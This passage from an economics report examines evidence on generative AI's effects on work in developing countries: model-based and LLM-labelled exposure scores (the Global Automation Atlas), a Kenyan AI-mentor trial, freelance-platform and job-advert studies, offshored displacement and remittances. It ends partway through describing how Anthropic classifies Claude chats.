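The balance between the first two effects depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for AI. When the price of AI falls 1% relative to wages, firms use 1.5% more AI per worker if the elasticity is 1.5, and 0.8% more if it is 0.8.

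In a simpler model without the effects on investment and household spending, formal employment would start to fall once the elasticity passed 1. In this model, the turning point is about 1.35 because cheaper AI also encourages investment. The next table shows results for elasticities below and above that point. The figures are changes added up over five years and multiplied by 1,000, so the actual changes are tiny.

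| | Elasticity of 1.5 | Elasticity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

Montes-Rojas and colleagues conclude that AI could reduce informality if it complements formal workers, but the informal share of work rises slightly in both columns of their own results. With an elasticity of 0.8, formal employment grows, but informal employment grows more because higher wages lead people to work longer hours and households buy more informal services. Another table shows income from informal work falling in the complementary case, which is hard to reconcile with higher wages and more informal hours.

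The assumption about how readily households switch from informal services to formal goods matters almost as much as the elasticity. If they switch readily, for example from street food to supermarket meals, more of their extra spending goes to formal firms. The turning point then rises to about 1.88, and the informal sector takes in fewer people. Cheaper AI is most likely to draw workers out of informality in this version of the model. If households instead want more of both together, formal employment can fall even when AI complements formal workers.

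Nobody has estimated the elasticity between AI and workers in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues base their range of 0.8 to 1.6 partly on the exposure scores in Ciaschi and colleagues' study. They treat a small rise in exposure with income as a sign of complementarity and a steep rise as a sign of substitution. But exposure scores don't measure what firms do when AI gets cheaper. Estimating the elasticity would require data on AI prices, AI purchases and hiring by the same firms, which no household survey collects.

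The model also assumes that informal firms never use AI, although a trader with a smartphone can ask a chatbot for advice. It does allow for other improvements in informal productivity, such as digital payments. These make informal work more attractive and slightly reduce formal employment. If AI made small traders much more productive, the model would presumably predict more and better-paid informal work.

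### An AI business adviser in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI helps small firms. They randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya to two groups. One group could ask an AI mentor on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4, anything about running their firms. The other got a standard business guide. The researchers tracked the firms' revenues and profits for about five months.

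The AI mentor made no detectable difference on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained about 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper. Those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8% to 10% worse off than similar firms without the mentor. An exploratory analysis of the chat logs in an early version suggested that the weaker group had asked for help with harder problems.

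There may still have been a small overall benefit, even though the study found no average effect. If half the firms gained 15% and the other half lost 8%, the average would be a gain of 3.5%, which would be easy to miss among 640 small firms whose sales vary from month to month. The estimated difference between stronger and weaker firms is also less certain than the estimated average, because it relies on smaller groups.

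Still, the trial shows a problem with calling this kind of work "complementary". The ILO index puts shopkeepers and market sellers among the jobs that AI could assist, but the AI mentor helped only the stronger entrepreneurs and harmed the weaker ones. Both groups could have the same occupation code, and more detailed codes would not separate them.

The results for employees look quite different. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of a company's customer support workers by 15% on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced. The assistant suggested replies to fairly similar problems, and managers could notice if something went wrong.

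A shopkeeper who asks AI whether to cut prices or borrow money for a second stall is asking a harder kind of question. The answer may sound sensible but be wrong for her local market, and nobody else in the business will check it. Gmyrek and colleagues list both studies among the early experiments in which the effects of AI varied widely. Comparing the two suggests that AI may help weaker workers most when a task is well defined and someone supervises it, although two studies of such different settings can't prove this.

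For a self-employed trader, saving time on tasks may matter less than getting a few quick decisions right, such as what to stock and whom to trust with credit. A better model than GPT-4 would probably give better advice, but the trader would still have to judge whether it suited her business. The 2024 Latin American study treated internet access as part of closing the digital gap. Access would let more people ask for advice, but it wouldn't make them better at judging it.

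## Asking a language model about each task in each country

Skills surveys can show that shopkeepers in Kenya and the United States do different tasks, but not whether the same task is equally easy to automate in both countries. Software can record deliveries much more easily if suppliers send digital invoices than if they write the amount on a scrap of paper. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to measure such differences by having Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap language model from Google, classify 18,797 O\*NET tasks in each of 124 countries. This produced 2.3 million labels, covering countries with about 99% of the world's population and GDP.

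### What the model had to decide

For each label, the model received only a task title of five to ten words and the name of a country. It got no figures on wages, electricity or software, so whatever it knew about the country came from its training. The instructions told it to think of ordinary workplaces around 2026, not leading firms, pilot schemes or systems paid for by a foreign donor. It then made five decisions:

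1. **Core.** What is the essential output of the task, or the part that takes most of the time?
2. **Technology.** Which of five types of technology could automate that core?
3. **Exposure.** At level 0, automation isn't credible. At level 1, technology may help but doesn't noticeably reduce human work. At level 2, it could take over a meaningful part of the task while people remain central. At level 3, it could take over most of it. Levels 2 and 3 count as exposed.
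4. **Substitution or augmentation.** If the task is exposed, would technology mainly replace workers or assist them, or are both about equally plausible?
5. **AI.** Would the automation work in much the same way without any component that has learned from data? If so, AI is not central to it.

This score uses a stricter test of exposure than most others. A task counts as exposed only if the technology is good enough and cheap enough that typical employers would cut the human work on part of it. The test includes cost, but only as estimated by the model.

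Much of the automation in the Atlas is not AI. The May version of the paper by Garg and colleagues gives the share of exposed tasks where AI is central:

| Type of technology | Example | AI is central, % |
|---|---|---|
| Physical execution | Robots that pick goods in a warehouse | 33 |
| Rule-based workflow | Payroll software | 34 |
| Planning and control | Software that plans delivery routes | 84 |
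| Information transformation | Translation | 98 |
| Inference and scoring | Detecting faulty products | 98 |

### Heat-treating metal in Belgium and the Congo

One O\*NET task is heat-treating parts with acetylene torches. The model classified it as exposed in Belgium. Its explanation was that induction heaters and robots can replace much of the manual work and do it faster and more consistently. It classified the same task as not exposed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with the explanation that the work is a manual craft requiring dexterity and judgement and isn't economic to automate with the country's current infrastructure.

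The model's conclusion is plausible, but part of its explanation is not, because holding a torch takes as much dexterity in Belgium as elsewhere. Differences in wages, power supply and the cost of buying and repairing machines are more likely reasons. Garg and colleagues accept that the model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answers.

The model rated some tasks no lower in poor countries than in rich ones. For calculating bills and commissions, its explanation in both Saudi Arabia and Burundi was that ordinary business software can do the work. For wound care, its explanations for Greece and Somalia were nearly the same: current technology can't replace the nurse's hands and judgement.

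### Exposure by country and occupation

The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. China's share is higher than the 57% average for the United States and Canada. The averages below come from the paper's regional figures and count each country once.

| Income group | Exposed, % of all tasks | Substitution only, % of exposed tasks | Augmentation only, % of exposed tasks |
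|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| Lower-middle | 33 | 36 | 8 |
| Upper-middle | 48 | 36 | 10 |
| High | 56 | 37 | 10 |

In nearly all the remaining exposed tasks, technology could plausibly either replace or assist workers.

These are shares of the O\*NET task list, not of workers or working hours. Trading commodity futures counts as much in South Sudan's total as a task that thousands of people there do every day. When Garg and colleagues weighted occupations by employment in 91 countries, richer countries still had higher exposure, but some countries' figures changed noticeably.

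The local labels differ most from the US benchmark in the poorest countries. In low-income countries, 43.2% of task-country pairs count as exposed under the US benchmark but not under the local label, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Survey-based scores show a similar pattern, but they reflect differences in the tasks workers do, while the Atlas reflects differences in the conditions for doing the same task.

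The next table gives average exposure levels, from 0 to 3, for some familiar occupations.

| Occupation | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and audit clerks | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Accountants and auditors | 2.32 | 1.22 |
| Cashiers | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| Software developers | 1.62 | 0.66 |
| Crop labourers | 1.59 | 0.33 |
| Childcare workers | 0.64 | 0.10 |

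Some of these scores look wrong. In rich countries, software developers score below truck drivers and about the same as crop labourers. But in the American scores by Dominski and colleagues, computer programmers have had one of the steepest rises in exposure to AI. The Atlas includes farm machinery and robots, which explains part of the difference but not why developers score so low.

The ranking of occupations by exposure also differs between countries. Its correlation with the US ranking averages 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones. On average, 7.0 of the ten most exposed occupations in the United States are also in the top ten in a high-income country, compared with 4.6 in a low-income one.

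These changes in order are still a small part of the total variation. Differences between occupations account for 48.8% of it and differences between countries for 43.9%. The remaining 7.3% is specific to particular occupations in particular countries. One score per occupation plus one adjustment per country would therefore reproduce nearly 93% of the variation. The country adjustment is also fairly predictable, because a few national statistics, such as income, internet use and schooling, account for about 93% of the variation in countries' average exposure. A government that only needs a rough estimate of its country's exposure could use those statistics instead of asking a model 18,797 questions.

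### More replacement than assistance?

Substitution-only exposure is larger than augmentation-only exposure in all 124 countries. Across all task-country pairs, 15.3% are substitution-only, 3.8% are augmentation-only and 22.2% are both. The balance leans furthest towards substitution in low-income countries, but only about 7% of all tasks there are substitution-only, compared with about 21% in high-income countries.

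The result depends heavily on how the instructions define augmentation. A task counts as augmented only if technology reduces the human work it requires. If a program helped a nurse catch more infections but saved her no time, the task would be at level 1, which doesn't count as exposed. Level 1 makes up 24.1% of all pairs, and if those tasks counted as augmented, augmentation would be more common than replacement overall.

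Global Automation Atlas' *Key Findings*, an undated web page that seems to describe an earlier version of the project, calls exposure "often augmentation-heavy". The page covers exposure to AI, not automation in general, and may use different definitions, but the reversal is still a reason to be careful with the October result.

The October result may be consistent with the ILO's finding that AI could assist more jobs than it could replace in poorer countries, because the Atlas classifies individual tasks and the ILO index classifies whole occupations. If software took over only a shop assistant's stock records, the Atlas would count that task as substitution, while the ILO index would classify the job as one that AI could assist.

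The type of technology that tasks are exposed to also differs by country income. In the May version, Garg and colleagues found that rule-based workflow software accounts for more than half of exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. The share for physical automation is roughly 5% in low-income countries and 25% in high-income ones. AI is central to 6% of all tasks in low-income countries, compared with 43% in high-income ones.

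Across 88 countries, women hold more of the jobs with substitution-only exposure than men do, by an average of 1.8 percentage points. This gap comes almost entirely from the occupations women work in. Comparing industries instead of occupations reverses the gap in high-income countries.

### Why the result for informality changes sign

Countries with more informal employment have fewer exposed tasks, but a larger share of those tasks are substitution-only. After Garg and colleagues adjust for income per person, however, more informality goes with a smaller substitution-only share. An invented example with four countries shows how this can happen:

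| Country | Informal employment, % | Substitution-only, % of exposed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer country A | 90 | 42 |
| Poorer country B | 70 | 46 |
| Richer country C | 50 | 36 |
| Richer country D | 30 | 39 |

Within each income level, the country with more informality has less substitution. Informality and substitution seem to rise together across all the countries because of the difference in income, as the two poorer countries have more of both.

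Garg and colleagues suggest that employers may have more reason to replace workers in formal jobs than in informal ones. Taxes and labour law make formal workers more expensive, and if productivity doesn't rise as much as the cost, machines become more attractive. They cite evidence from Brazil that stricter enforcement against informal hiring raises labour costs, especially for less productive formal firms. Formal firms may also keep better records and have better access to credit, which makes automation easier.

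The Atlas can't test these ideas, though they are reasonable. The model had no information about whether a formal or an informal worker did each task, so the result compares countries rather than workers. The result may also depend on how Garg and colleagues adjusted for income. They assumed a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of income, but the substitution-only share falls between low-income and lower-middle-income countries and then hardly changes. A straight line fits that pattern poorly, and the leftover error could affect the result for informality.

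### Tests against real technology use

To find out whether country-specific labels add anything to fixed scores, Garg and colleagues compared them with three sets of data on technology use.

| Data | Countries | Result with country-specific labels | Result after removing general differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank survey of technology in firms | 12, including Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, Bangladesh and Kenya | Prediction error falls by 13%; better in 11 of 12 countries | No detectable relationship |
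| Eurostat survey of firms using AI | 23, all in Europe | Error falls by 8%; better in 19 of 23 countries | Correlation of −0.30 |
| Claude use by task | 95 | – | Coefficient of 0.021 |

In the first two tests, they predicted each country's technology use from the other countries' data. The last column covers the variation left after removing country averages and industry or task averages. It shows whether the labels can identify, for instance, that Kenyan banks are more advanced than Kenya's general level and the banking industry's would suggest.

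The World Bank survey is the most relevant test for poor countries. Eight of its 12 countries are low-income or lower-middle-income, and interviewers asked firms what technology they used for ordinary business functions. But the model with fixed scores was a rather weak baseline, because it had no information about countries and so could not have predicted that Korean firms use more advanced technology than Ethiopian ones. Adding income per person to the fixed scores might have reduced the error just as much, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

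The Eurostat comparison was fairer because the fixed scores were paired with an index of how prepared each country is for AI. The labels still improved the predictions, but the data included no poor countries. Once country and sector averages were removed, the labels' correlation with the outcome had the wrong sign.

Garg and colleagues tested whether tasks with higher exposure scores in the Atlas for a given country make up a larger share of that country's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, relative to their share worldwide. The association is positive but tiny. The coefficient is 0.021, and the scores account for about 0.04% of the variation left after removing country and task averages. Grouping tasks into 34 broad activities raises the coefficient to 0.193 and the share of variation explained to about 4%. Giving more weight to each country's more common uses makes the estimates imprecise.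 People who use Claude in a poor country are also unlikely to work in the typical workplaces that the instructions describe.

The best evidence that the model's exposure estimates reflect more than each country's income comes from national data on work-related chatbot use. After controlling for income, internet access and region, work accounts for a larger share of Claude and ChatGPT conversations in countries with higher exposure, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.50. Exposure has a weak relationship with overall use of ChatGPT and a slightly negative one with overall use of Claude.

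Together, the tests moderately support the country averages but provide almost no support for the individual labels. If a Ghanaian ministry looked up whether accountants in Ghana can automate tax returns, it would be relying on a label that nobody has checked.

### Would another model give the same answers?

Garg and colleagues had a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, label about 18,000 of the tasks. The two models agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a task was exposed. They chose the same exposure level 48.1% of the time and were within one level of each other 95.0% of the time. Among exposed tasks, they agreed on substitution or augmentation only 48.5% of the time, which further weakens the finding that substitution is more common than augmentation.

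The instructions for this comparison named no country, so it doesn't show whether a second model would also place South Sudan at 3.3%. That is the more important question for the Atlas. Rerunning a few hundred tasks for 20 countries with several models would be a cheap way to check.

Disagreement between models is a general problem for scores of this kind. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and scoring rules and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. In some of their results for the United States, the choice of model changed a significant negative effect into an insignificant positive one. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the researchers, reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14%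 to 51%, depending on the model.

Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, they also object that the method is circular, because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. I think circularity matters less for the Atlas than whether the model has enough information about workplaces in 124 countries, since many of the Atlas's questions are about payroll software or factory machines, not language models.

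### Knowledge or stereotypes?

People have written far more about offices in London than about offices in Juba, so a language model has much less text to learn from about South Sudan. Its answers may instead reflect generalizations about poor countries. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* cites a warning from Yin and colleagues that any bias in a model carries over into its scores.

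Some explanations read like stereotypes. The model rates interviewing people and recording their answers as exposed in Tunisia, because of digital survey tools and automatic transcription, but not in Guinea, supposedly because the work there depends on rapport, trust and the subtleties of local languages. Tunisian interviewers need rapport and trust too, but there may be a real difference between the countries, since speech recognition is probably worse in Guinea's main languages than in Arabic.

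Garg and colleagues compared the model's explanations for each task in one rich and one poor country. Only 0.4% of the pairs are nearly identical, so the model did more than change the country's name. But stereotypes about the two countries could also produce different explanations. The section *What the atlas measures, and what it does not* in Global Automation Atlas acknowledges that the country conditioning is "model-mediated" and not a direct observation of institutions.

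Garg and colleagues also searched the model's explanations for recurring themes. Machinery and digital records come up more often in explanations for exposed tasks, while paper files, local knowledge and personal trust come up more often for unexposed ones. For example, checking a land title is easier to automate where the registry has formal rules than where a clerk has to know whom to ask. The paper presents these themes as hypotheses to test, which seems right because they describe the model's explanations rather than how the work is actually done.

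Researchers could help separate the model's knowledge from stereotypes by describing a country's wages, power supply and software use without naming it, and seeing whether the answers change. A better check would use local people. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) treats the result that experts would produce with a careful set of rules as the standard for a measurement like this. For the Atlas, that could mean asking accountants, factory managers and shop owners in a few poor countries to label several hundred tasks from their own work.

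### American tasks and wider automation

The labels vary by country, but every occupation keeps its American task list, so the Atlas measures whether a Lao shop could automate what an American shopkeeper does. It gives analytical tasks the same weight everywhere, although Gmyrek and colleagues found fewer of them in poorer countries. It also leaves out tasks that are common in Laos but rare in the United States. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that O\*NET omits local work, especially informal work, and want to extend the task list.

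Survey-based scores account for differences between countries in the tasks people do, but not in the conditions for doing them. Combining the two approaches would require local task lists and local judgements about each task, which no one has yet produced for a large group of poor countries.

The breadth of the word "automation" is easier to deal with, because the Atlas also gives the share of tasks where AI is central. Across American occupations, that share has a correlation of 0.61 with the AIOE, while overall exposure has a correlation of only 0.10. The 61.6% figure for China is therefore not an estimate of AI exposure, and the AI share is the better measure to compare with the ILO or IMF figures.

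Garg and colleagues argue that looking only at AI would miss much of the automation that is feasible in lower-income countries. That is a good reason to use the wider measure, since losing her job to payroll software harms a clerk in Bujumbura whether or not the software uses AI. Their argument also implies that ministries in the poorest countries may learn more from how earlier office software changed clerical work than from forecasts about chatbots.

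## Freelance platforms and job adverts as tests of the scores

Online freelance platforms let researchers compare exposure scores with actual hiring. A firm in Sydney can hire someone in Dhaka to write product descriptions or repair a web page, and the platform records the task, the price and the date. Many of the sellers live in developing countries. If the scores are accurate, demand for the tasks with the highest scores should have changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

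Freelance work should also react to AI sooner than ordinary employment. A freelance contract often covers a single task, so once software can do that task, the worker has no other tasks left under the contract. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank case study of digital services, gives this as the reason AI has already replaced some freelancers.

Most researchers in this area use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose translation contracts on a platform fall from 100 a week to 70 after ChatGPT's release, while event-planning contracts fall from 100 to 90. A general slowdown could explain ten of the lost translation contracts, and researchers using this method would attribute the other 20 to AI. This estimate is right only if both kinds of work would have changed by the same amount without AI.

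### Contracts with workers in developing countries

In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) applied this method to contracts on a large global platform from January 2022 to December 2024. The clients range from small firms to Airbus and IBM. The workers live in 145 countries, and 91% of the transactions cross a border. On such platforms, most demand comes from the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and much of the supply comes from South Asia.

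Contracts on the platform list the required skills, so Betai and Chen scored skills instead of occupations. For each of more than 2,700 skills, they asked GPT 100 times how well generative AI could do the work with minimal human input, compared with a human. On a scale from 0 to 1, software engineering scored 0.94, proofreading 0.91 and soldering 0.29.

GPT seems to have given skills lower scores for being obsolete as well as for being hard to automate. COBOL, an old programming language that AI can write, scored 0.28, and the near-forgotten website MySpace scored 0.14. Demand for obsolete skills was presumably shrinking anyway, which would make the measured effect of AI too small.

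Compared with a skill that AI could not do at all, a skill of average exposure lost 34% of its contracts and 43% of their total value. The number of active workers fell by 35%. One results slide puts the fall in value at 53%, but this looks like a slip. The estimates are in logarithms, so the percentage change is:

change = e^(coefficient × exposure) − 1

The coefficient for contract value is −0.820, and average exposure is about 0.65. Their product, −0.53, corresponds to a 41% fall, close to the 43% that Betai and Chen give elsewhere.

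Even the smaller figures are easy to misread because no skill on the list has an exposure of zero, so comparing two real skills is more useful. The coefficient for the number of contracts is −0.608, which means that a skill with an exposure of 0.9 lost about 17% of its contracts relative to one with an exposure of 0.6.

These losses are also relative to less exposed work. If clients moved the money they saved on proofreading to that work, the gap would overstate the total decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies cut spending. Programming skills are among the most exposed on the list, so the method could attribute part of that slump to ChatGPT.

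The losses were concentrated among workers in developing countries, and Betai and Chen found no effect in developed ones. This fits poorly with country-specific scores, which generally rate workers in poorer countries as less exposed than people with the same job title in richer ones. One possible explanation is that workers in poorer countries sell simpler tasks under the same skill label. An American copywriter might plan a whole campaign, while a Bangladeshi one writes 50 product descriptions for a fixed price. The platform may also have too few sellers from rich countries for the method to detect a moderate fall.

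### Larger contracts for the workers who stayed

Freelancers who stayed on the platform had 37% fewer contracts, but the average contract was worth 41% more. Together these changes imply about 11% less income (0.63 × 1.41 = 0.89), although Betai and Chen found no statistically significant net effect. The calculation leaves out freelancers who stopped getting work.

The average value of contracts can rise without people moving to more complex work. If a freelancer has ten jobs worth $20 each and two worth $200, then loses all the small ones, her average contract value rises from $50 to $200 while her income falls from $600 to $400.

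Other results suggest that some of the work became more complex. Clients in exposed fields offered larger budgets and asked for more skills per project. But the gains went to a small group, as the share of jobs and earnings going to the top 1% of workers in those fields rose by 17 to 20 percentage points.

Workers who changed skills mostly moved to closely related ones and tended to choose skills with higher exposure. Betai and Chen interpret this as learning to work alongside AI. But their score measures how well AI can do the work with hardly any human help, so some of these workers may instead have moved from one shrinking market to another. Workers who changed skills also leaned slightly towards skills that involve dealing with people. They did not move systematically into AI skills, even though the workers who learned them had the largest gains in earnings.

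### Writers, translators and their clients

According to The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu's *Who Is AI Replacing?* covers an earlier period, using about two million job listings in 61 countries from July 2021 to July 2023. Postings for automation-prone work, such as writing and coding, fell by 21% relative to postings for manual-intensive work. The Decoder reports a fall of more than 30% for copywriting. Postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after companies released AI image generators.

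Teutloff and colleagues (2025) separated skills that language models can substitute for from skills they complement, similar to the ILO's split between automation and augmentation. According to Gmyrek and colleagues' summary, demand grew only for skills that complement AI or have little to do with it, and collapsed for writers and translators. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, including Teutloff, reports that demand fell by 20% to 50% for substitutable skills, and that it also fell for beginners in work that AI complements. The label "complementary" may therefore reassure an experienced web developer but mislead someone looking for a first contract.

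Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study of the platform Upwork that found much smaller early effects. Freelancers in exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings than others. These figures compare two groups of real workers, whereas Betai and Chen's 34% is relative to a hypothetical skill with no exposure, so the two results are closer than they look.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) measures businesses' spending on freelance marketplaces, using payments by business customers of Ramp, an American financial technology company. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in late 2025, according to TheNote's *New study tracks how businesses quietly replaced freelancers with AI tools*, while AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that had used a marketplace in early 2022 had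 stopped by mid-2025. Some of those that stopped may have hired freelancers only during the pandemic.

| Study | Data | Main result | Identifies workers in poorer countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betai and Chen | Contracts, 2022–2024 | 34% fewer contracts at average exposure | Yes |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job postings, 2021–2023 | 21% fewer postings for automation-prone work | No |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Demand for groups of skills | Demand fell for substitutable skills and grew for some others | No |
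| *Payrolls to Prompts* | Firms' spending, 2021–2025 | Marketplace share down from 0.66% to 0.14% | No |

The last three results show that clients wanted less of certain work, but not who would have done it. Sellers in developing countries do much of the work on such platforms, so they probably bore a good part of the loss, though only Betai and Chen's data show this directly.

### Job adverts in India and the rest of South Asia

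Far more people work for an employer than through a freelance platform, and online job adverts can be used to track demand for these employees. Hurulle and Ekanayake describe how Copestake and colleagues (2024) used Indian adverts to study demand for AI skills. An advert for a machine-learning engineer is a reasonable sign that a firm is building its own AI, but counting such adverts would miss a firm whose clerks just use a chatbot.

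The Indian study used Webb's exposure measure, which is based on AI patents identified by terms such as "supervised learning" and "neural networks". The measure therefore reflects the AI of the 2010s, such as programs that forecast sales or flag suspicious payments, and is a poor guide to how ChatGPT affected Indian hiring.

More recently, the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* combined job adverts with the AIOE and the IMF's measure of complementarity. After November 2022, adverts for the more exposed jobs fell relative to those for less exposed jobs. Jobs with low complementarity, including software developers, accountants and proofreaders, account for the drop. Demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to demand for machine operators. Adverts for lawyers, teachers and architects, whose jobs are exposed but have high complementarity, followed much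 the same trend as adverts for less exposed jobs. According to the South Asian Herald, the World Bank's full report puts the overall fall in the most exposed occupations at around 20%. Jobs that required AI skills paid 30% more than other professional jobs.

The IMF measure passed this test, one of the few in a poorer region. American ratings of working conditions identified the South Asian jobs for which adverts fell.

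A fall in foreign spending on services would also have produced much the same pattern, because South Asian firms sell software, call-centre services and accounting to clients abroad, while lawyers and teachers mostly serve people nearby. The timing of the drop also raises doubts about whether AI caused it, because it began immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around the tool.

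A larger comparison of countries shows little effect in poorer ones. World Bank economists examined 555 million job adverts from 84 countries between early 2021 and mid-2025, according to AMRO's summary of *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026). In high-income countries, adverts for the occupations most vulnerable to substitution fell by 5.8% relative to other occupations, and the effect grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the fall was much smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers controlled for how sensitive occupations were to interest rates, so their results avoid one of the main doubts about the freelance results.

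The South Asian results can still be right. Among countries with similar incomes, the researchers found more displacement where more people spoke English well and where the economy specialised in digital services trade. Both are true of India. An average over all poorer countries would hide a fall in India if little had changed in most of the others.

### More exports, fewer young workers

An effect of AI on payrolls should appear first in India and the Philippines. India's IT and outsourcing industry employs more than five million people, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. The Philippine industry employs about 1.8 million, 1.6 million of them in contact centres, and exported $29.4 billion of digital services in 2023.

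Cucio and Hennig identify outsourcing as the Philippine sector with the highest share of jobs at risk of displacement. Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed 40 firms and 20 workers in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. Most saw AI as a co-worker or coach, and firms described job losses so far as modest. Managers have an obvious reason to say this, and workers who had already lost their jobs would not have been in the sample. Job adverts in the Philippines already show weaker hiring of junior staff.

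A World Bank presentation from February 2026 reports that as South Asia's outsourcing industry rapidly adopted AI, its exports surged and younger workers with upper-middle skills lost jobs. Export revenue alone would suggest that AI had helped the industry, without showing these job losses.

Company figures from India also show weak hiring. A CNA report reposted by Hiru News says that the country's top IT firms added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025/26 financial year, compared with thousands a year earlier. Tata Consultancy Services, one of the largest, had cut 12,000 jobs. These numbers have no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the slowdown AI caused.

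### Workers who appear in neither kind of data

Neither platforms nor adverts cover most workers in poorer countries. Betai and Chen cite a World Bank estimate that 12.5% of the global workforce does online gig work, but that must include many people who take only an occasional task. Everyone on the platform they study has an internet connection, and 94% give English as their main language. Hurulle and Ekanayake warn that online adverts over-represent formal, white-collar and digital jobs. Adverts also miss jobs filled by word of mouth. A builder in Lahore, for example, usually hears about work from a cousin or a foreman.

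The poorest countries hardly appear in these data. The 44 least-developed countries accounted for 0.2% of the world's exports of digital services in 2023, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. Surveys of firms and workers don't cover them either. Those used in the ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) come from Australia, Denmark, Germany, South Korea, Kuwait, the United Kingdom and the United States.

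The evidence therefore tests exposure scores mainly for office work that people can do remotely. For writers, translators and call-centre agents, the scores have predicted falls in demand fairly well. The results provide almost no evidence about whether the scores for farmers or market sellers are right.

### Losing work to AI that someone else adopted

Freelance contracts fell mainly for workers in developing countries, whereas job adverts fell mainly in rich ones. These findings are compatible if the AI adoption that has affected work so far has been by firms and consumers in rich countries. Local employers in Kenya or Bangladesh may have changed little, but a Kenyan who works for foreign clients can still lose work.

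Some Kenyan ghostwriters have already lost work to AI without any Kenyan employer adopting it. They wrote essays for British and American students, and The Hustle reports that demand plummeted in 2023 because the students started using ChatGPT instead.

Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* (2025) describes an MIT report that found firms were getting real gains from AI by replacing outsourcing companies and outside agencies while keeping their own staff. Cancelling a contract is easier than dismissing employees, so job losses can appear in outsourcing hubs such as Manila before they appear in the client companies' own offices.

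An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A contact centre in Manila earns 90% of its revenue from American clients and 10% from Philippine ones. AI could handle 30% of the calls of any client that adopts it, and 60% of the American clients have adopted it, but only 10% of the Philippine ones.

work lost = automatable share × Σ [revenue share(b) × adoption(b)]

The sum runs over the buyers' countries b. With Philippine adoption alone, the contact centre would lose 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of its work. Counting each group of clients separately gives 0.30 × (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 16.5%.

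Exposure measures that adjust for a country's own computers, internet access or typical workplaces are closer to the 3%. The adjustments make sense for a clerk at the local water company but are misleading for one who answers calls from Ohio, for whom an unadjusted American score may well be more accurate. About two-thirds of developing countries' exports of digital services go to high-income countries, so many of their most exposed office workers serve customers there.

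AI adopted abroad can also bring work to developing countries. Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025), in *Gen AI Changes the Value Proposition of Foreign Remote Workers*, compared South African and American workers who used generative AI and found that it made them more interchangeable, which makes the cheaper workers more attractive to hire. Wong (2025), in *Levelling the playing field*, reports on a study in which AI helped freelancers who weren't native English speakers compete with those who were. Both results concern who gets hired when a client still wants a person to do the job, so these effects do little for a translator whose client no longer wants a human translator.

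AI can affect a family's income through a relative's job abroad, even if nobody at home works for a foreign client. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) adds remittances, the money migrants send home, to a measure built on the ILO index. Jobs in Tajikistan have below-average exposure, but remittances from Russia equal 37% of its GDP. Because Russia is highly exposed, counting this income moves Tajikistan above the average. Exposure also rises substantially in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, where remittances equal about a quarter of GDP and more than 80% of the money comes from the United States.

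The dependence is real, but a host country's average exposure is a poor measure of the risk to migrants' income. Many Tajiks in Russia work on building sites, and many Central Americans in the United States build, clean or cook. Those jobs have low exposure to generative AI in both countries. A better estimate would use the migrants' own occupations and allow for indirect effects, such as American office workers losing their jobs and hiring fewer cleaners.

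## What records of AI use show across countries

Freelance contracts and job adverts show which work clients stopped buying, but not what people do with AI, which chatbot companies can observe directly. Anthropic and OpenAI publish country statistics based on conversations with Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few labs hold most such data. Anthropic has let three outside research groups design their own studies, but most researchers can use only what the labs publish.

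### How a chat becomes a statistic

For its January report, Anthropic (2026) had a Claude model sort the chats:

1. **Sample.** The company drew one million chats at random from those on its consumer site and apps between 13 and 20 November 2025.
2. **Country.** The user's internet address gives the country. Anthropic drops chats that come through services known to hide a user's location.
3. **Task.** Claude matches each chat to a task in O\*NET.
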